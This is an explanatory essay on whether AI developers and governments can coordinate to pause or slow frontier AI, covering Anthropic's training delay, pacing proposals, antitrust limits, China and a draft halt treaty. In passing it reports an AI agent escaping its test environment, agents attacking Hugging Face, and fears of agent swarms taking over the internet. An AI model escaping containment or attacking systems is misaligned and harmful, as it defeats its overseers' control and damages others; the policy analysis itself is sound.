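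The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each developer would stop if the others did, when developers believe the chance of catastrophe is above 3 per cent. That threshold depends on how much of the damage they expect to pay for. If each expected to lose $2 trillion instead of $400 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.6 per cent, so strict liability could make developers more willing to stop.

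Convincing one developer of the danger may change nothing, because both have to believe in it before either will stop. If A puts the chance at 5 per cent and B at 1 per cent, B will carry on whatever A does. A can work this out, so it carries on too, even though it expects to lose $20 billion on average.

A penalty for carrying on could also change the developers' incentives. At a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a penalty above $8 billion would make stopping the better choice if the other developer also stopped (an assurance game), and one above $10 billion would make it the better choice whatever the other did. The AI Kill Switch Act's highest fine, $20 million a day, comes to about $3.6 billion over six months, which is too little to do either in this example.

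Quick detection may work better than a fine. Suppose the $10 billion builds up evenly over the six months, and A restarts as soon as it catches B cheating. If detection takes two weeks, B gains less than $0.8 billion, but both are then racing again and face the $4 billion risk, so B would have done better to stop. The same is true if A notices at any point within about five weeks. Developers that can check on each other therefore have much less to fear from stopping first.

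### What if each developer thinks it is the safer one?

The example treats both developers as equally dangerous, but a real developer may think it is safer than its rivals. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a discussion of Anthropic's latest delay, a reader named Roger Dearnaley defends the company's refusal to stop alone. He argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60 per cent when anyone else in the race does.

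The argument is valid if the percentages are right. But staff at a competitor could make the same argument with the names reversed, and the two companies cannot both be the safer one. The argument also covers only two kinds of race and leaves out a joint stop. If stopping together would give a 95 per cent chance of a good result, a developer that believed Dearnaley's numbers should still prefer to do that, and should be willing to give up some business to make it happen.

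### What did six weeks cost Anthropic?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay one model's pretraining until January. The delay was a precaution, unlike the pauses that incidents forced on OpenAI, and it was only partial, since research and sales continued. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

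Dario Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of that lead over an American competitor and 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China.

Those percentages assume that a six-week delay in training sets progress back six weeks. Lifland (2026) gives a much lower estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. His group, the AI Futures Project, models how quickly AI might automate AI research. In its model, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The researchers kept working during the delay, so they may start training in January with a better method than they had in November.

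The two estimates measure different things. Customers may well get the next model six weeks late, while the company's underlying research hardly slows. The delay could therefore cost Anthropic sales without making the world much safer.

Competitors were ready to take those sales. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. Independent tests ranked it third for general intelligence, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). On coding tasks it scored 59 and cost $6.86 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58 and cost $15.47. A programmer who tired of waiting for Anthropic could switch to Google and pay less than half as much.

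But Anthropic was also releasing models, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the model it delayed would probably not have reached customers for months anyway. Google's releases therefore show how close the competition is, but they don't show how far the delay has set Anthropic back. Investors did not seem worried. UNN reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, although an index provider was adding the company that day, so index funds had to buy its shares.

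Developers may lose more ground to competitors during longer stops. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the competitive harm as real but does not quantify it. Even after the pause, OpenAI had one of the two top-ranked models in mid-November.

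If a developer's own researchers also lost access to its models, each week of an emergency shutdown could slow the developer more than a week's delay to a training run. A study published in November by the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Without that help, four weeks of research would produce about two weeks' progress. Losing two weeks matters in a three-month race, but it would not usually change who is ahead.

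### Can outsiders tell that a developer has stopped?

Anthropic's six-week delay could reassure competitors only if they believed it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, says that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway.

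There is some evidence that the delay is real, because Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month to protect the weights. The blogger accepts that something changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But investors read a prospectus once, and a competitor would need confirmation every few weeks that the stop was still in force.

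The embedded evaluators Amodei has proposed could fill this gap by confirming to other developers that a training run had not started, without revealing how the company planned to run it. In the example above, that would easily meet the five-week limit.

### From a firm promise to conditional ones

Anthropic once promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

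This is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma would behave. The exception also covers close races, the most dangerous situation, when every developer has the least time for safety work. A promise to stop whenever all competitors stop would be more useful, because it would give them a reason to join. Anthropic made such a pledge in June, and techtrenches.dev dismissed it as one the company would never have to keep, since some competitor would always refuse. The November delay didn't depend on what competitors did, so it seems to go further than either commitment required.

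A July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", drew 1,134 signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The letter did not demand an immediate stop, but said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Its main request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*).

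*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposes slowing AI development without halting it. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. The slowdown would start with evaluators embedded at each company, followed by coordination among democracies and finally with authoritarian governments.

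Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who lead or help lead Anthropic's main American competitors, all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) cautioned in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. If the developers were in an assurance game, such statements could help by making each more confident that the others would slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, the statements would provide little reassurance, because even a developer that planned to carry on would want its competitors to slow down.

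### What would the new proposals require?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moves from promises to legislation. According to Diario TI's summary, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei concedes that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that does not comply could endanger the public. His proposed law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety had improved to match.

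Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version of the waiting period. Lifland's group estimated what each version would achieve if companies applied it to every improvement in their models.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

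These are medians from a speculative model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. If they are roughly right, the United States could adopt the longer wait alone and stay ahead of China even with a lead of only six months, but the wait would use up most of that lead.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and to show that safeguards are adequate before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone settles how compliance would be checked and violations handled, a developer has little reason to expect its competitors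 to comply.

Some lawmakers want to go as far as a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and promoted the bill he has introduced with Bernie Sanders. Under a ban, American companies could stop without losing ground to each other, because none of them could gain by carrying on. The ban would not bind companies abroad, and opponents of any slowdown argue that China will not stop.

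### Is it a bid to shut out competitors?

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know their proposals were a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

A company that wants everyone to be safe and a company that wants to keep out newcomers could both ask for the same regulation. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a sincere company would wait for a law before stopping, so waiting does not prove bad faith. The details of the law are better evidence of motive. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, which spares most start-ups. A waiting period burdens whoever has the most capable model, so it is an odd choice for a leader trying to protect its position.

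Capability thresholds deserve suspicion because they could favor established companies. If regulators set one just above the models that Anthropic and OpenAI already sell, a challenger would have to pay for the same tests without the same revenue. A publisher of open-weight models might find it impossible to comply, because it can't withdraw a model that later fails a test. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by having a public agency set the thresholds and pay for smaller companies' tests.

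Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race on both safety and capability by trying to lead on both. He considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, an industry that copied Anthropic would be more careful but still unsafe.

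### May competitors agree to stop?

American companies cannot simply agree to stop together, because under the Sherman Act of 1890 an agreement between competitors to limit production is usually illegal. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

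Developers could face the same answer if they agreed to delay new models for safety's sake. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The law leaves several options, however:

- A developer can stop on its own and announce it publicly.
- Competitors can lobby together for a law that stops them all.
- They can share technical warnings, such as details of a jailbreak that works on several models, as long as each decides for itself what to do.
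- The government can order every developer to stop, in which case they need no agreement.
- Congress can exempt safety agreements from competition law.

The US Defense Production Act is a partial model for an exemption from competition law. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A standing agreement for AI could let developers tell each other within minutes what they had stopped and why. Without one, company lawyers might spend the first hours of an emergency deciding whether sharing that information was legal.

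### Would China stop?

Amodei admits that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, because beyond that point projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He also rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

In September Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work, but the American lead over China that he describes is only 6 to 12 months. Slowing down within the United States could not provide that much time unless the lead grew. Amodei wants to extend it by restricting China's access to chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and has room to take reasonable precautions.

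Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so no American lead could be long enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Pausing first could succeed if the two countries are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma China would use the time to catch up.

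The argument that China will not stop is a serious one against a halt of several years, but it is weak against an emergency shutdown of several days. If American developers stopped for a month while China continued at the same pace, a six-month lead would shrink to five months. It could shrink by even less, because Chinese companies could not train their models on the answers of American models that were offline. Dearnaley believes Chinese companies have fallen behind partly because American ones have made this practice, called distillation, harder.

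China has also shown some concern about the danger, although Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody there was having a similar moment of alarm. Chinese law already requires some AI providers to stop service when they discover a major security threat, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has helped propose red lines for dangerous models. Neither would bind China in a race for superintelligence, but both give negotiators a starting point.

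In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The channel does not oblige either side to stop anything, but a government could use it to explain that an AI agent from its country had escaped by accident, before the other side mistook the incident for an attack. The government could also report which of its own systems it had already shut down.

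Each side would have to decide how much to reveal. A warning without evidence may look like a trick to slow the other side down, but a full description of a dangerous technique could teach the other side to use it. Common measurements would help, because officials could report that a model had crossed an agreed level without explaining how. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed such measurements and shared rules for incident reports four days before the two governments announced their channel.

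### A draft agreement to halt

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft of a binding agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so. People could keep using existing AI applications.

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. That is about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations only under monitoring. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors could visit.

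The limit of sixteen chips fits the thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at a typical 40 per cent of their top speed would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a cluster just below the limit could therefore do a small run in secret, but would need years for a forbidden one.

Inspectors would verify the limits by tracking chips and checking what they were used for. Members would also ban research that made superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the most intrusive part and probably the hardest to enforce, since a new training method can be written down in a few pages. The draft relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and other sources to detect such research. Members could go as far as sabotage against a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway, which would bring back many of the dangers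 of mutual assured AI malfunction.

The draft agreement addresses the problem in the game by letting each side see whether the other has stopped, so a side that cheats can expect a response before it gains much. MIRI's researchers admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it. They also admit that better training methods could make its thresholds too high, so an agreement would need someone with the authority to lower them quickly.

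### Could a crisis bring agreement?

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the policy institute Chatham House in 2026, examine how crises might help governments break their deadlock over AI. Past crises offer encouraging precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and countries adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986.

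In the game, a crisis can raise both sides' estimates of the danger at once. If both estimates rose from 1 to 5 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game, and a credible offer might then be enough to get both sides to stop. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have had a small effect of this kind. It was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down, and his competitors endorsed his essay two months after the attack. But the attack had not led to a binding rule by December.

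A crisis can also make agreement harder. If Americans blamed a rogue AI for a blackout while Chinese officials suspected an American cyberattack, only the Americans would come to see AI as more dangerous. Investigators trusted by both sides might settle such a dispute, but governments would have to choose them before the crisis.

Governments would also need an agreement ready to sign, because nobody can design an inspection system in the few weeks when leaders are most frightened, and later those leaders may lose interest. Drafts such as MIRI's could therefore be useful even though no government would accept them today.

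### Does a halt store up a later jump?

A common objection to halts is that chips and training methods would keep improving while nobody trained large models. When the halt ended, developers could use all the improvements at once and make a sudden leap. Researchers call the unused potential an "overhang".

Suppose the world's AI computing power grows tenfold in two years, as in the forecast that MIRI's researchers cite, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given model to a third each year. After a two-year halt, developers could train a model with the equivalent of 90 times as much computing as before (10 × 9). They would have skipped the models in between, whose smaller failures might have warned them what to expect.

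The jump would take AI no further than it would have gone without the halt, because developers who never stopped would have had the same chips and methods by then. But the progress would come in one step. Whether this is more dangerous depends on how people use the two years. The halt helps if safety research advances a great deal without new models to study, but it may waste much of the time if that research mostly depends on studying them, as Amodei's 2023 view implies.

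The factor of 90 is also probably too high for a real halt. Investors fund new chips because they expect better models to earn money, so developers would order fewer chips if they could not train those models. A halt could also forbid the large experiments that researchers often use to test new methods. MIRI's draft would restrict both large experiments and dangerous research. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would also leave less progress stored up than a ban on releases alone.

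Governments could gradually release the progress that built up during a shutdown. If they doubled the size of the largest permitted training run every three months, the limit would take about 20 months to rise by a factor of 90, and testers could examine a new model at each step. But governments would have to keep enforcing the limit just when companies most want it lifted.

The strongest version of the objection is that the more progress is stored up during a halt, the more a developer gains by breaking it. In the assurance game with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the reward for carrying on alone was $10 billion. If stored-up progress raised that reward above $18 billion, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again and the halt could collapse. Inspectors would therefore have to get better at catching cheats as the halt went on.

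The objection applies much less to an emergency shutdown. At the same rate of improvement, effective computing would grow by only about 9 per cent in two weeks, compared with about 30 per cent during Anthropic's six-week delay. Anthropic's researchers could use that gain as soon as training began in January.
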